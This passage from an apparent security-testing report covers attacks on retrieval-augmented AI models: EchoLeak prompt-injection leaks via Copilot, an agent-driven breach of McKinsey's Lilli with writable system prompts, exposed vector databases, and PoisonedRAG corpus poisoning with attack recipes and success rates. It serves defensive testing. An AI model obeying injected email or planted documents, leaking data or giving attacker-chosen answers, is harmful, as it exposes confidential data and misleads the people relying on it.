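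The plan for the firm's assistant counted a test as failed if the browser contacted an outside server. That test would have missed EchoLeak, because the browser contacted only Microsoft's servers. A better criterion is whether the outside server receives anything, whichever machine sends it.

### Mapping boundaries in another system

Reddy and Gujral recommend that security reviews map data flows and possible abuses, and that they cover prompts, retrieval and the display of answers as well as the usual interfaces. One way to do this is to record two things at each point in the pipeline: the least trusted person who could have written text there, and the most sensitive thing that the text could affect. For the firm's assistant, where only finance can read the invoice mailbox, the map looks like this:

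| Point in the pipeline | Least trusted writer | Most sensitive thing within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | Anyone with the address | Nothing beyond the email itself |
| Prompt for a sales clerk | Any employee, through the wiki | Files that sales may read |
| Prompt for a finance employee | Anyone with the address | Finance documents |
| Answer in a finance employee's browser | Anyone with the address | Finance documents and an internet connection |

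The map shows that a supplier's hidden text can reach the finance employee's prompt but, if the permission filter works, not the sales clerk's. A tester with limited time should therefore run most of the injection tests as a finance user. Permission tests usually use an account with fewer privileges, such as the clerk's, but here that would miss the most dangerous route.

The map also shows that risk accumulates along the pipeline. The email is harmless in the mailbox but becomes dangerous when it shares a prompt with finance documents and the answer can trigger a request to an outside server. The firm could block the attack at any of these points, for example by keeping outside email out of prompts that contain finance documents or by displaying answers as plain text.

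### Where the boundary can hold

Specialists disagree about whether a language model can enforce the boundary at the third crossing, between instructions and data.

In his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues for treating the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose authority a request carries. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it can't reliably make that check. If an owner can't tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions, he suggests the task may not suit a language model.

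He also passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, Copilot could not have read internal files while the stranger's email was in the prompt. The rule is easy to check, but it would prevent an assistant from combining a client's emails with internal notes on the same project, which is a common reason to use one.

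David C's position implies that a tester should assume the injection has already worked. The tester can replace the model with a short program that outputs whatever an attacker would want, leave the rest of the system unchanged, and record what data leaves and which tools respond. The results don't vary from run to run and remain valid when the vendor changes the model. On Copilot, this test could have found the open route to outside servers before anyone wrote a malicious email. It doesn't measure how often a real attack would get that far, so it can't help an owner decide which of two equally harmful routes to fix first when one is easier to exploit.

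The argument for training models to give instructions priority over data is also good. Much of an employee's work arrives in emails from outsiders, and the employee may want the assistant to do what a client's email asks. A fixed rule can't tell that request from a hostile one, because the difference depends on what the text means and what the employee wanted. Limits on outgoing data also don't stop an assistant from including a false account number for a supplier in an otherwise normal answer. Training can reduce both problems, and it can work against wording that no filter anticipated. Reddy and Gujral recommend training on paired malicious and harmless examples, including some designed to fool the model.

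Testing a trained defence produces a rate, such as how many of a thousand attacks succeeded, which applies only to the version of the model tested. The attacks have to be adapted to that version, since old attacks may fail only because the model has trained on them. The tester also has to count the legitimate instructions that the model now refuses.

A third group of designs are meant to let a model read untrusted text without letting that text decide what happens. David C names the paper by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this approach. Their design is called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts particular values, such as a date or an address. Conventional software runs the program, tracks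 where each value came from, and checks a policy before every action.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send meeting notes to the client whose address is in an email. Under CaMeL, a hostile email could supply a false address, but it couldn't add a step that searches the finance files. A policy could also block sending internal notes to any address that came from outside, or require the employee's approval first. The best argument for CaMeL is that these limits hold even if an attacker fully controls the output of the model that reads the email.

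The design has drawbacks. Someone has to write the policies, and strict ones will interrupt legitimate work. Some requests can't become a fixed program because the steps depend on what the document says. The reading model can still return a false value. In a later paper, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe different architectures for different situations.

Testers of such a system mainly examine the conventional software. They try to make it lose track of a value's origin, for example by having the assistant save outside text in an internal document and then read it back. They also look for actions that no policy covers. EchoLeak would be a good test case because the data leaked when the browser displayed Copilot's answer, without Copilot calling a tool to send it. A version of CaMeL that checked every tool call but treated the displayed answer as harmless could still leak in the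 same way.

EchoLeak gives only limited support to enforcement outside the model, because the link filter and the content security policy were both fixed rules outside the model and both failed. The filter did not handle one link format, and the policy's approved list included a forwarding service. Engineers could find and correct both faults, but they have no list of the wordings that would deceive the classifier. For protecting confidential data, the stronger choice is therefore to put the firm boundary outside the model and use training to reduce the number of attacks that reach it. False answers need no outgoing request, so preventing them depends more on training and checks by people.

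Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences in a table, and expect lists of allowed addresses, a strict content security policy, a controlled image proxy and human approval to stop the zero-click leak. They mark prompt separation, restrictions by origin, output format rules and monitoring as failing to stop it. Elsewhere they write that EchoLeak would fail by design if outside emails never contributed to answers about internal projects, which is hard to reconcile with marking restrictions by origin as a failure. They also attribute the marks to "our tests", although they state that they ran no experiments. The table is better used as a list of predictions to test than as evidence for choosing a defence.

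Microsoft advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to combine probabilistic defences with ones that follow fixed rules. Its own fixed rules include blocking known methods of extracting data, so testers still have to look for unknown ones. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* records a later flaw that also let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through Copilot. Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw by the time it published the record.

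### A catalogue for drawing boundaries

Two testers who draw a boundary map by hand may produce different maps. The security meta-model by Nouyep and colleagues is more systematic. It divides a RAG system into 11 modules, from document collection to generation, and assigns eight attack surfaces to them. To follow the boundary at ingestion, it separates document collection from preprocessing and indexing, which other descriptions often treat as one stage.

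Their catalogue connects each attack to the surface where it starts, the weakness it exploits and the risk it creates. Each risk must affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, and software rejects entries with missing connections. A penetration tester can trace an entry point to the possible harm, or a defence back to the attacks it should stop. Of the 38 attacks, 16 start with documents. In text-only systems, 12 of these exploit the same weakness, a failure to verify that data is authentic.

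To adapt the catalogue to one system, the user answers six questions:

- Does it handle text only, a knowledge graph, or images and other media?
- Who can add documents?
- How exposed is it to the network?
- Does it remember conversations?
- Where does the model run?
- Can it take actions?

Fixed rules then remove risks that can't apply and mark others as more or less serious. For Copilot, a text-only system with open ingestion, internal users, conversation memory, a cloud model and no ability to act, 36 of the 41 risks would remain. The rules would remove one risk specific to graphs and four specific to other media, and would mark three confidentiality risks as more serious because the model runs in the cloud.

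The question of who can add documents is the easiest to answer wrongly. If a tester described Copilot's sources as internal because only employees can use the assistant, the rules would mark four poisoning risks as reduced. The method lets a reviewer see that judgement but can't correct it.

Nouyep and colleagues evaluated the meta-model mostly on paper. The last eight of the 43 publications they used required no new types of entry or connection, which suggests that the structure fits the published research. They also compared the catalogue with OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language model applications, and judged that it covers seven fully and two partly, with one out of scope. In a worked example of a shopping search engine that handles images and accepts documents from anyone, the rules removed only one of the 41 risks. They argue that the main benefit is ranking the remaining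 risks, but the rules raised the priority of only three.

The coverage figures may be too high. OWASP's category of improper output handling covers software that processes a model's answer without checking it, as Copilot's display software did. Nouyep and colleagues count the category as fully covered based on three risks: conflicting passages, hidden advertising and a form of denial of service. None of these involves a browser loading an attacker's image.

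One person extracted and classified the entries, and the researchers didn't measure whether a second person would have made the same choices. They haven't tried the method on a production system or with working testers. The catalogue treats each attack separately, so it lists injection and data theft but not an attack that combines them. A tester could use it to find the entry points in Copilot, but would still have to work out by hand how one email could lead to a request from Microsoft's own server.

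## Ordinary software flaws around the index: the McKinsey Lilli breach and exposed databases

In March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall reported that it had broken into Lilli, the assistant that McKinsey's consultants use to search the firm's research. CodeWall reached the database directly through a flaw in an ordinary web interface. It didn't have to deceive a language model, whereas EchoLeak depended on a model obeying a stranger's email. Conventional penetration testing of web interfaces, databases and accounts is therefore part of any RAG assessment.

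Lilli is a large RAG system. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, told the technology news site The Stack that the firm had used OpenAI's embedding models to process all its knowledge into vector stores. Lilli searches these stores by meaning and by keyword, re-ranks the results, filters them for relevance and writes an answer with citations. CodeWall reportedly bypassed all of these steps when it broke in.

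### How a web request reached the database

A web application receives requests at addresses called endpoints, each of which performs one function. CodeWall reports in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that its autonomous AI agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints. Most required a login, but 22 didn't, and one of those wrote users' search queries to the database.

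A request to such an endpoint contains pairs of field names and values, such as "query" and "hotel limit Madrid", and the server uses both to build a database command. Lilli's developers had parameterised the values, which is the standard protection against SQL injection, but the server copied the field names directly into the command. Anyone who invented a field name could therefore write part of the command. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameters protect values but not the names of tables and columns. Developers have to check names against a fixed list instead.

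The agent found the fault because the database's error messages repeated the field names it had sent. It made fifteen further attempts, learning more about the command from each error, until the server returned live data. It also found that the server returned a record to anyone who supplied its identifier, without checking whether they were authorized to see it. By combining the two flaws, the agent could read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the break-in took two hours and cost $20 in model usage.

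CodeWall didn't publish the requests it sent, so outsiders can't check each step. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, finds the chain of flaws plausible but questions the claimed two-hour timeframe, because this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly. Detailed error messages could have sped up the extraction.

### What McKinsey confirmed

McKinsey confirmed in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) that a researcher had alerted it to a vulnerability, and said it fixed the issue within hours. Its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey gave no figures and didn't say whether the flaw allowed anyone to change data. Claims about the extent of the breach therefore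 rely on CodeWall's account.

| Subject | Claimed by CodeWall | Confirmed or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Read and write access to the whole production database without a login | McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability but not its type or reach |
| Document chunks | 3.68 million, with storage paths and file metadata | Not confirmed |
| System prompts | 95 configurations for 12 types of model, with the prompts in the writable database | Not confirmed |
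| Chat messages | 46.5 million, in plain text | Number not confirmed |
| Files | 728,000 | Disputed: a person close to McKinsey said the files were elsewhere and never at risk |
| Vector stores at OpenAI | More than 266,000 | Not confirmed |

The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes the 728,000 items as file names, but CodeWall's own post counts them as files and says that download addresses were also available.

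Some retellings claim more than CodeWall did. A security director quoted in The Stack refers to 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall counted 95 configurations, which included both prompts and model settings. It said separately that it could write to the database that held the prompts, and it didn't claim to have changed any. About the 3.68 million chunks, it said only that anyone could read them. An attacker could also have rewritten the corpus if the chunks were in the same database as the prompts, but CodeWall doesn't establish that they were.

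*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* distinguishes between data an attacker could reach, data the attacker read, and data the attacker took. The agent could have counted 46.5 million messages by querying the database for the number of rows, without opening any of them. CodeWall's figures may describe the data its agent could reach, while McKinsey's denial may be about the data that was accessed, in which case both could be true. A penetration test report should give the three amounts separately, with evidence for each.

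CodeWall sells automated security testing, and Price told the Financial Times that he was its only employee, so the firm had a strong reason to present a dramatic result. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team read and amended the post before publication, which would have given them a chance to object to the numbers. He is the only source for that as well. He regards McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws as permission to test, although nobody has shown that the policy covered Lilli's production database. In a commissioned test, the client and tester agree in writing on which systems are covered before any work starts.

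### Why write access is worse than read access

An attacker who can write to the database, rather than only read its current contents, can change what the assistant tells everyone afterwards.

Changing the system prompts, the operator's standing instructions to the model, gives an attacker the most power. CodeWall argues that one database command could have rewritten Lilli's prompts, without a software release for anyone to review. The new instructions could have skewed financial advice or made the model put confidential information into answers that consultants then pasted into client documents. They could also have made the model follow commands hidden in retrieved files, which would undo the operator's protection against prompt injection.

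D'Angelo extends the concern to retrieval settings and access metadata. At the firm with the travel policy, an attacker might change one field on a payroll chunk from "finance" to "all staff". The permission filter, working as designed, would then give the chunk to a sales clerk. An attacker with write access to the chunks can also poison the corpus without getting a document through ingestion. In a demonstration on a Chroma database, the security firm UpGuard (2025) uploaded misleading documents, removed correct ones and replaced others with text that sent users to attacker-controlled resources.

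Fixing the web interface stops further theft, but an altered prompt remains in use until someone notices it. CodeWall claims that such a change leaves no log trail. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* calls this too absolute, since some organisations log database changes and keep earlier versions of their configuration. A tester can check one system by changing a prompt in the test copy and seeing whether anyone raises an alarm. If a flaw allowed write access, the owner also has to compare the prompts, metadata and chunks with a copy from before the flaw existed.

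### Vector stores open to the internet

Lilli's database was behind an application, but other organisations have connected vector stores directly to the internet without a login, so anyone who scans for them can find them.

In November 2024 Trend Micro, a security company, searched for two vector stores, Chroma and Weaviate, and for two programs that run language models, Ollama and llama.cpp. Its survey now serves mainly as a baseline. Later counts cover different products and use different definitions:

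| Date | Source | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Trend Micro | Chroma servers running openly | About 240 |
| November 2024 | Trend Micro | Weaviate servers without authentication | Over 70 |
| November 2024 | Trend Micro | Ollama servers without authentication | Over 3,000 |
| November 2024 | Trend Micro | llama.cpp servers without authentication | 57 of 80 |
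| April 2025 | UpGuard | Chroma databases that returned data to anonymous users | 406 of 1,170 |
| July 2025 (published) | Trend Micro (2025) | Chroma servers without authentication | Over 200 |
| July 2025 (published) | Trend Micro | Redis servers without authentication | 2,000 |
| July 2025 (published) | Trend Micro | Ollama servers without authentication | Over 10,000 |

FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* gives a second-hand count of 2,500 Chroma servers exposed to the internet in late 2025, from TrendAI, Trend Micro's research arm. This is better compared with UpGuard's 1,170 than with its 406, because an exposed server can still require a password. The 406 also leaves out databases that were open but empty. The counts suggest that more Chroma servers became reachable during 2025, but they don't show whether a larger share lacked a login. The rise in open Ollama servers is better supported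 because the same company made both counts.

There are examples from 2026 but no comparable total. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes an exposed Qdrant vector database containing more than a hundred pages of internal documents on uranium mining.

Many open databases hold nothing of value. UpGuard found that most of the 406 it studied were experiments, though one contained customer support chats and another leaked personal data about people who create content for the design company Canva. Orca Security, which sells a product for finding such databases, reports finding medical records, facial recognition data and passwords. In one database of support tickets, customers had included their passwords for other services, and the researchers used those passwords to log in to the services.

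One cause is that the software often comes with authentication turned off. According to Chroma's documentation, which UpGuard quotes, the user must enable it. Elasticsearch, an older search engine, also came with authentication off until its developers changed the default after many leaks.

### Flaws in the database software

A login doesn't protect a database from a flaw that an attacker can use before logging in. HiddenLayer's *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* describes CVE-2026-45829, a remote code execution flaw in Chroma that lets an outsider run their own program on the server. A request can specify an embedding model for Chroma to load, and Chroma's Python server could load it before checking the sender's permission. Loading a malicious model gave the attacker control of the server process.

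The flaw entered Chroma in version 1.0.0 and was still present in version 1.5.8. According to Orca Security, an independent researcher first reported it in November 2025 and HiddenLayer reported it in February 2026, but Chroma's maintainers didn't answer. They released version 1.5.9 shortly before the disclosure, but it was unclear whether that version fully fixed the flaw. Of the Chroma servers that HiddenLayer found on the internet, 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later, which is the affected range, though HiddenLayer didn't claim to have confirmed that all of them were exploitable.

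Milvus, another vector store, had an authentication bypass. According to *CVE-2026-26190*, a record from Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, Milvus opened a second network port for monitoring that accepted the full range of commands without a login, so anyone who could reach the port could change data and manage credentials. A debugging function on the port also had a predictable default password. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and was fixed in versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10.

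A third class of flaw is the outdated component. Trend Micro reports that researchers at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest broke into the Redis vector database through an old version of Lua, a scripting language built into Redis. Checking Redis's version number may not reveal such a flaw, so the tester also needs a list of the components inside each product.

### What the tester checks

To check authentication, the tester calls every endpoint, including those that appear only in the application's code, first without a login and then as an ordinary user. Sampling is a poor substitute because a tester who picked ten of the more than 200 endpoints at random would have had at most a 5% chance of including the one with the injection flaw. The tester should also vary the field names in each request, not just the values.

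The network check starts with scans of all ports, one from the internet and one from an ordinary office computer. Milvus shows why scanning only the documented port isn't enough, and the Chroma flaw shows why the check is needed even when the password works. The database should accept connections only from the servers that need it.

Service credentials are the passwords that programs use to log in to each other. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* claims that its agent found one in code that the consultancy Bain sent to every visitor's browser, and that the account could read and write across 11 databases. A tester therefore searches public code for passwords and lists what each account may do. For example, an endpoint that records searches needs only to add rows to one table. If its account can also edit a system prompt, the tester reports that as a finding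 even without a known injection flaw, because a flaw discovered later would let an attacker change the prompt.

Document parsers open files from strangers, and a flaw like Chroma's in a parser would give an attacker access to whatever the parser can reach, although none of these cases began that way. To test a parser's isolation, the tester runs a harmless program in its place and records which files, passwords and network addresses the program can access. A parser that only turns PDFs into text should have access to very few of them.

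Backups contain the same chunks and prompts as the live database, often under different permissions, so the tester tries to read them with ordinary accounts. The tester also checks where the system exports data. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports that a database at Boston Consulting Group still pointed to a deleted cloud storage folder. An attacker could have created a folder with the same name and received any data the system exported there.

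Logs should record who changed a prompt, a permission or a chunk, but they should not contain secrets. In the Bain case, CodeWall says it found 36,869 employee login tokens, each valid for a year, in an activity log. Anyone who could read the log could have used the tokens to act as those employees without a password.

### Is AI security mostly application security?

D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, argues that much of what people call AI security is still software security, data security and control of configuration. The cases above support him on how attackers get in. Missing logins, SQL injection and excessive privileges are well-known flaws with known fixes, and a tester who knew nothing about language models could have found them. But that tester might have underestimated how serious the Lilli breach was by treating the prompts as just another table of text.

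However, these cases can't justify the word "mostly" because they don't show what proportion of flaws are of each kind. They come from people who scan for open ports and faulty web interfaces, so those are the flaws they contain. The catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues has the opposite bias because it draws on published research about attacks on RAG.

EchoLeak fits the claim only in part. The gap in the link filter and the forwarding service were web flaws, but the email reached Copilot through a mailbox that worked as intended. Corpus poisoning can work without any software flaw. If an employee with permission to edit the wiki enters a false hotel limit, the login, database and permission filter all work correctly, and a conventional penetration test would not detect the false entry.

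Standard testing can miss even ordinary flaws. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the injection flaw for more than two years, and that ZAP, a widely used web scanner, also missed it when CodeWall ran a scan. McKinsey hasn't confirmed this history, and Price sells an alternative to these testing methods. But *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* also reports that most tools concentrate on values and can overlook field names.

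Conventional testing is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and it should come first. If an outsider can rewrite the system prompt, 1,200 injection runs against the current prompt are weak evidence of how the system would behave with the attacker's prompt.

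## Planting documents in the corpus: the PoisonedRAG experiments

A conventional penetration test would miss a false hotel limit that an employee planted in the firm's wiki. Researchers have, however, measured how often such texts change a system's answers. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attack of this kind, according to *Architecture Matters* (2026), a comparison of RAG designs. Zou and colleagues planted five short texts per targeted question in a collection of 2.7 million and got their chosen false answer to 97% of those questions. They published the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Poisoning now makes up 28.4% of the literature on RAG security, more than any other topic, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

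### The threat model and the two conditions

The attacker in these experiments picks a target question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false target answer, such as Apple's Tim Cook. The attacker can add a few texts to the corpus but can't read the rest of it, and can't inspect or query the language model. In the black-box setting, they can't query the retriever either. In the white-box setting, they have the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a product uses a public embedding model, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default.

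A planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the search returns it among the top results for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer after reading it. These can conflict. For example, a text that only repeats the question would rank near the top but would not contain the false answer.

Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two parts, one to make the model give the false answer and one to get the text retrieved. For the first part, they had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer. If a model given only this passage didn't repeat the answer, they asked for a new passage. This took fewer than three requests per text on average. The second part was the target question, which they put in front of the passage. In the white-box setting, they also adjusted these opening words to bring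 the text's embedding closer to the question's.

### Results on three collections

The experiments used three public question-answering datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA come with texts from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO comes with web documents collected through Microsoft Bing. Zou and colleagues selected 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset. They planted five texts for each question, and the system retrieved five texts to answer it. Without an attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

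The table gives the black-box results with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model and Contriever, a public embedding model, as the retriever.

| Dataset | Texts in the corpus | Planted texts per million, for one question | Planted share of the retrieved texts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 1.9 | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 1.0 | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.6 | 89% | 91% |

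The five texts planted for each question make up about 0.00019% of the 2,681,468 texts in the NQ corpus. The researchers attacked ten questions at a time, which brings the share to 0.0019%. Both figures understate the danger, because the model reads only the retrieved texts, and 96% of those were planted. The attack still succeeded for 94% to 100% of the target questions in a chatbot built on a larger corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

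Across eight language models, black-box attacks succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. White-box access added little, so keeping the embedding model secret is unlikely to give much protection on its own. Two RAG designs that assess the retrieved texts before relying on them lowered the success rate to between 73% and 87%. An agent that searched in several steps gave the false answer to between 52% and 72% of the questions.

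PoisonedRAG also tested the two parts of the planted text, the question and the passage, separately. On NQ, the question alone filled all five places in the search results but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The passage alone filled about half the places and produced the false answer 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the passage alone succeeded every time because it was already similar enough to the question for the search to return it.

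The attack also had little effect on questions it did not target. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other NQ questions, the black-box texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed no answers. An owner who checks the assistant with a fixed set of ordinary questions would therefore probably see nothing wrong.

The researchers tried four defences:

- Rewording the question before the search reduced success on NQ from 97% to 87%.
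- Filtering out texts with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text's wording is, failed because the planted passages were fluent. A filter strict enough to catch most of them also removed many clean texts.
- Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, since every planted text was different.
- Retrieving 50 texts instead of five, so that most were clean, still left a success rate of 41% on HotpotQA. It also gives the model far more text to process for each question.

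### Splitting success into retrieval and generation

The two conditions give a simple way to break down a success rate:

success = r × g

Here r is the chance that the search returns the planted text for a target question, and g is the chance that the model gives the false answer once the text is in the prompt.

Suppose a forged travel policy reaches the prompt for 60% of the test questions, and the model repeats the false limit in half of those cases. The attack's success rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The firm then switches to a newer model that repeats the false limit only one time in ten, and the rate falls to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The retrieval flaw remains, since the forged policy still reaches the prompt for 60% of the questions, but a report that gave only the final rate would show an 80% improvement. A more persuasive forgery or another change of model could make the false limit appear in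 more answers again. If the attacker added a hidden instruction to the same page, it would reach the prompt for the same 60% of questions.

The formula needs a correction when the model sometimes gives the false answer without any planted text. If that happens with probability b, the observed rate is:

r × g + (1 − r) × b

This baseline can be large. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) found the attacker's answer in 17 of 100 HotpotQA responses before planting any documents. They detected it by matching words, so some of these responses may have mentioned the false answer without endorsing it.

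The value of g also depends on the other texts in the prompt. In the original experiments on NQ, the attack succeeded 48% of the time when one of the five retrieved texts was planted, 84% when three were, and 100% when all five were. A tester should therefore record how many planted texts reached each prompt.

### How later benchmarks changed the results

The original success rates are out of date. PaLM 2, the model on which the attack reached 97%, was already unavailable when Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as their default model, and also made larger versions of each dataset by adding more texts that contained the correct answers.

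Two other teams repeated the PoisonedRAG attack as a baseline for their own attacks. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers attackers who can plant only one text per question. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026), Nie, Li and colleagues added chunking and a re-ranker, which many real systems have but the original experiments left out. The table shows how PoisonedRAG's black-box attack performed on NQ under these conditions.

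| Source | Model | Conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | PaLM 2 | Original experiment | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Original corpus | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Some extra correct texts | 11% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Many extra correct texts | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Original corpus, with a defence called TrustRAG | 5% |
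| *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | GPT-4o | One planted text | 52% |
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-4o | No chunking or re-ranking | 88% |
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-4o | Chunking and re-ranking | 13% |

The rows don't form a trend over time, because the researchers didn't all use the same questions, scoring rules or number of planted texts. Comparisons within one team's results are safer.

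The fall from 97% to 62% seems to come mostly from generation, because the retrieval score was 0.96 in both experiments. Zhang and colleagues think the change of language model is the likely cause. All ten models they compared were vulnerable, though Claude was much less vulnerable than the others. Extra correct texts affected both retrieval and generation. They pushed planted texts out of the results, which lowered the retrieval score to 0.48 and then 0.19, and they contradicted the planted texts that remained.

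Newer attacks regained much of the lost effectiveness. The best attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* succeeded 89% of the time with one planted text and GPT-4o, compared with 52% for PoisonedRAG. A variant of that attack also held up better in the enlarged NQ corpora, where Zhang and colleagues measured 50% and 20%.

Re-ranking appears to be a strong obstacle only when the attacker hasn't planned for it. A re-ranker prefers passages that answer the question directly, and chunking can separate the false answer from the words that get the text retrieved. When Nie and colleagues wrote texts to account for both re-ranking and chunking, the success rate rose from 13% to 92%. In their main setting, the attacker has open models of the same type as the victim's re-ranker.

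Both figures should be treated with caution because they come from one preprint by the inventors of the adapted attack. PoisonedRAG's original texts were short enough to fit in the largest chunks tested (512 characters), so it isn't obvious why chunking would break them at that size. The preprint also claims at least 91.5% success over a range of settings, but its table gives about 72% at one end of that range.

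The scoring rule can affect the measured results as much as the defence does. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the response contained the false answer's words. This worked fairly well for them. When they read GPT-4's answers on NQ, they judged 92% of the attacks successful, compared with 97% under the rule. The rule is less suitable for testing a defence, because a defended model may mention a false claim to reject it.

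Dahal and Xiong demonstrated the problem by running each question on a clean and a poisoned corpus, with and without a defence. With one planted text per question on HotpotQA, word matching found 60 false answers in 100 before and after they added their version of TrustRAG, because the defence had removed 20 matches and introduced 20 new ones. When they used another model to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim, the count fell from 35 without the defence to 11 with it. They also read the 40 pairs of answers whose word-matching result had changed, and confirmed 16 of the 20 removals but only six of the 20 new false answers.

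A model used as a judge also needs checking. In a comparison with human readers on 95 answers, the judge gave a clear verdict on 69, and 64 of those verdicts matched the readers'. It gave no clear verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to ordinary HotpotQA questions were correct, so Dahal and Xiong couldn't establish whether the defence made the system less useful.

They also found that adding an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsed false answers on HotpotQA from 35 to 61. Two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 apparently successful attacks with one planted text, but none of 96 with five. Presumably a planted text no longer stands out when most of the retrieved texts are planted. A tester should therefore vary the number of planted texts.

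The lower success rates may not carry over to a company's private documents. TrustRAG filters suspicious texts and then compares the rest with the model's own knowledge, which helps when the question is about a public fact. No model has learned the firm's hotel limit in training, and the corpus may hold only one correct document on the subject, whereas the enlarged test collections held many. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats the subject of a corpus as the main security variable and points out that earlier work didn't measure how that subject affects detection. None of the experiments described here included a model released in 2026, so a tester has to measure g on the model the firm uses.

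### Do attackers know the question and have write access?

The attackers in the PoisonedRAG experiments knew the exact question and had a way to put texts into the corpus. Real attackers may lack these advantages.

An attacker can often succeed without knowing the exact wording of a question. The black-box texts began with a copy of the target question, yet the attack still succeeded for 87% of the NQ questions after GPT-4 had reworded the questions. At the firm, a supplier who wants to change the account number for its payments can guess that someone will ask for that number. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that targets opinions on a whole topic rather than one question.

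Other attackers need to know only a trigger word, and try to make the system refuse any question that contains it. Zhang and colleagues tested three such attacks on NQ, all requiring the retriever's parameters. AgentPoison succeeded 99% of the time, BadRAG 35%, and Phantom never, because the search didn't return its texts. Zhang and colleagues also found that poisoning worked less well in conversations, where the system uses earlier turns to rewrite each question before searching. The objection is therefore strongest for long conversations and weakest for predictable questions about one subject.

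Zou and colleagues added their texts directly to the datasets, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get write access to a real corpus, or whether the texts would survive Wikipedia's editors or a company's document review. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and they mention fake news sites and company insiders as other possible routes.

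However, the attack requires little access. Dahal and Xiong planted five texts per question on NQ and then tried each one separately. In 91 of the 92 cases where the attack had worked, at least one text was enough on its own. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports high success from a single text across six models. But a real corpus may contain planted texts from several attackers who want different answers. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) cites recent benchmarks whose designers consider single-attacker success rates misleading for this reason.

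Access differs between sources in the same system, so no general figure can describe it. Outsiders can send mail to the firm's invoice mailbox, whereas an edit to the wiki probably leaves an employee's name in the page history. An insider who can write to the vector store could also change a vector without changing its text, which the next section covers.

### A poisoning test for the firm's assistant

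The firm's test plan already included putting a false hotel limit on a wiki page and comparing 30 answers before and after. The experiments suggest expanding this test. The tester still lists who can write to each source and sends the documents through the real ingestion steps, which the published experiments mostly skipped. The test copy of the corpus should also resemble the real one in subject and in how many documents answer each question.

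Before planting anything, the tester records a baseline. A colleague who hasn't seen the false text writes 100 questions about hotel limits in different wordings. The tester runs them and saves the retrieved chunks and the answers. The tester then adds a harmless page on the same subject, since any new page can displace an old one from the results, and afterward replaces it with a page of similar length that states a false limit.

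The tester counts only answers that present the false limit as policy, and has a person read a sample of them. When a false answer appears, the tester removes the planted chunk from the saved prompt without replacing it and runs the question again. If the false limit disappears in repeated runs, the planted page was the cause. When Dahal and Xiong removed the five planted texts this way on NQ, 87 of 90 new false answers disappeared.

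Here are some invented results, which use the values of r and g from the earlier example and a baseline of 2%:

| State of the test system | Questions that retrieved the added page | Answers that gave the false limit as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean corpus | None | 2 |
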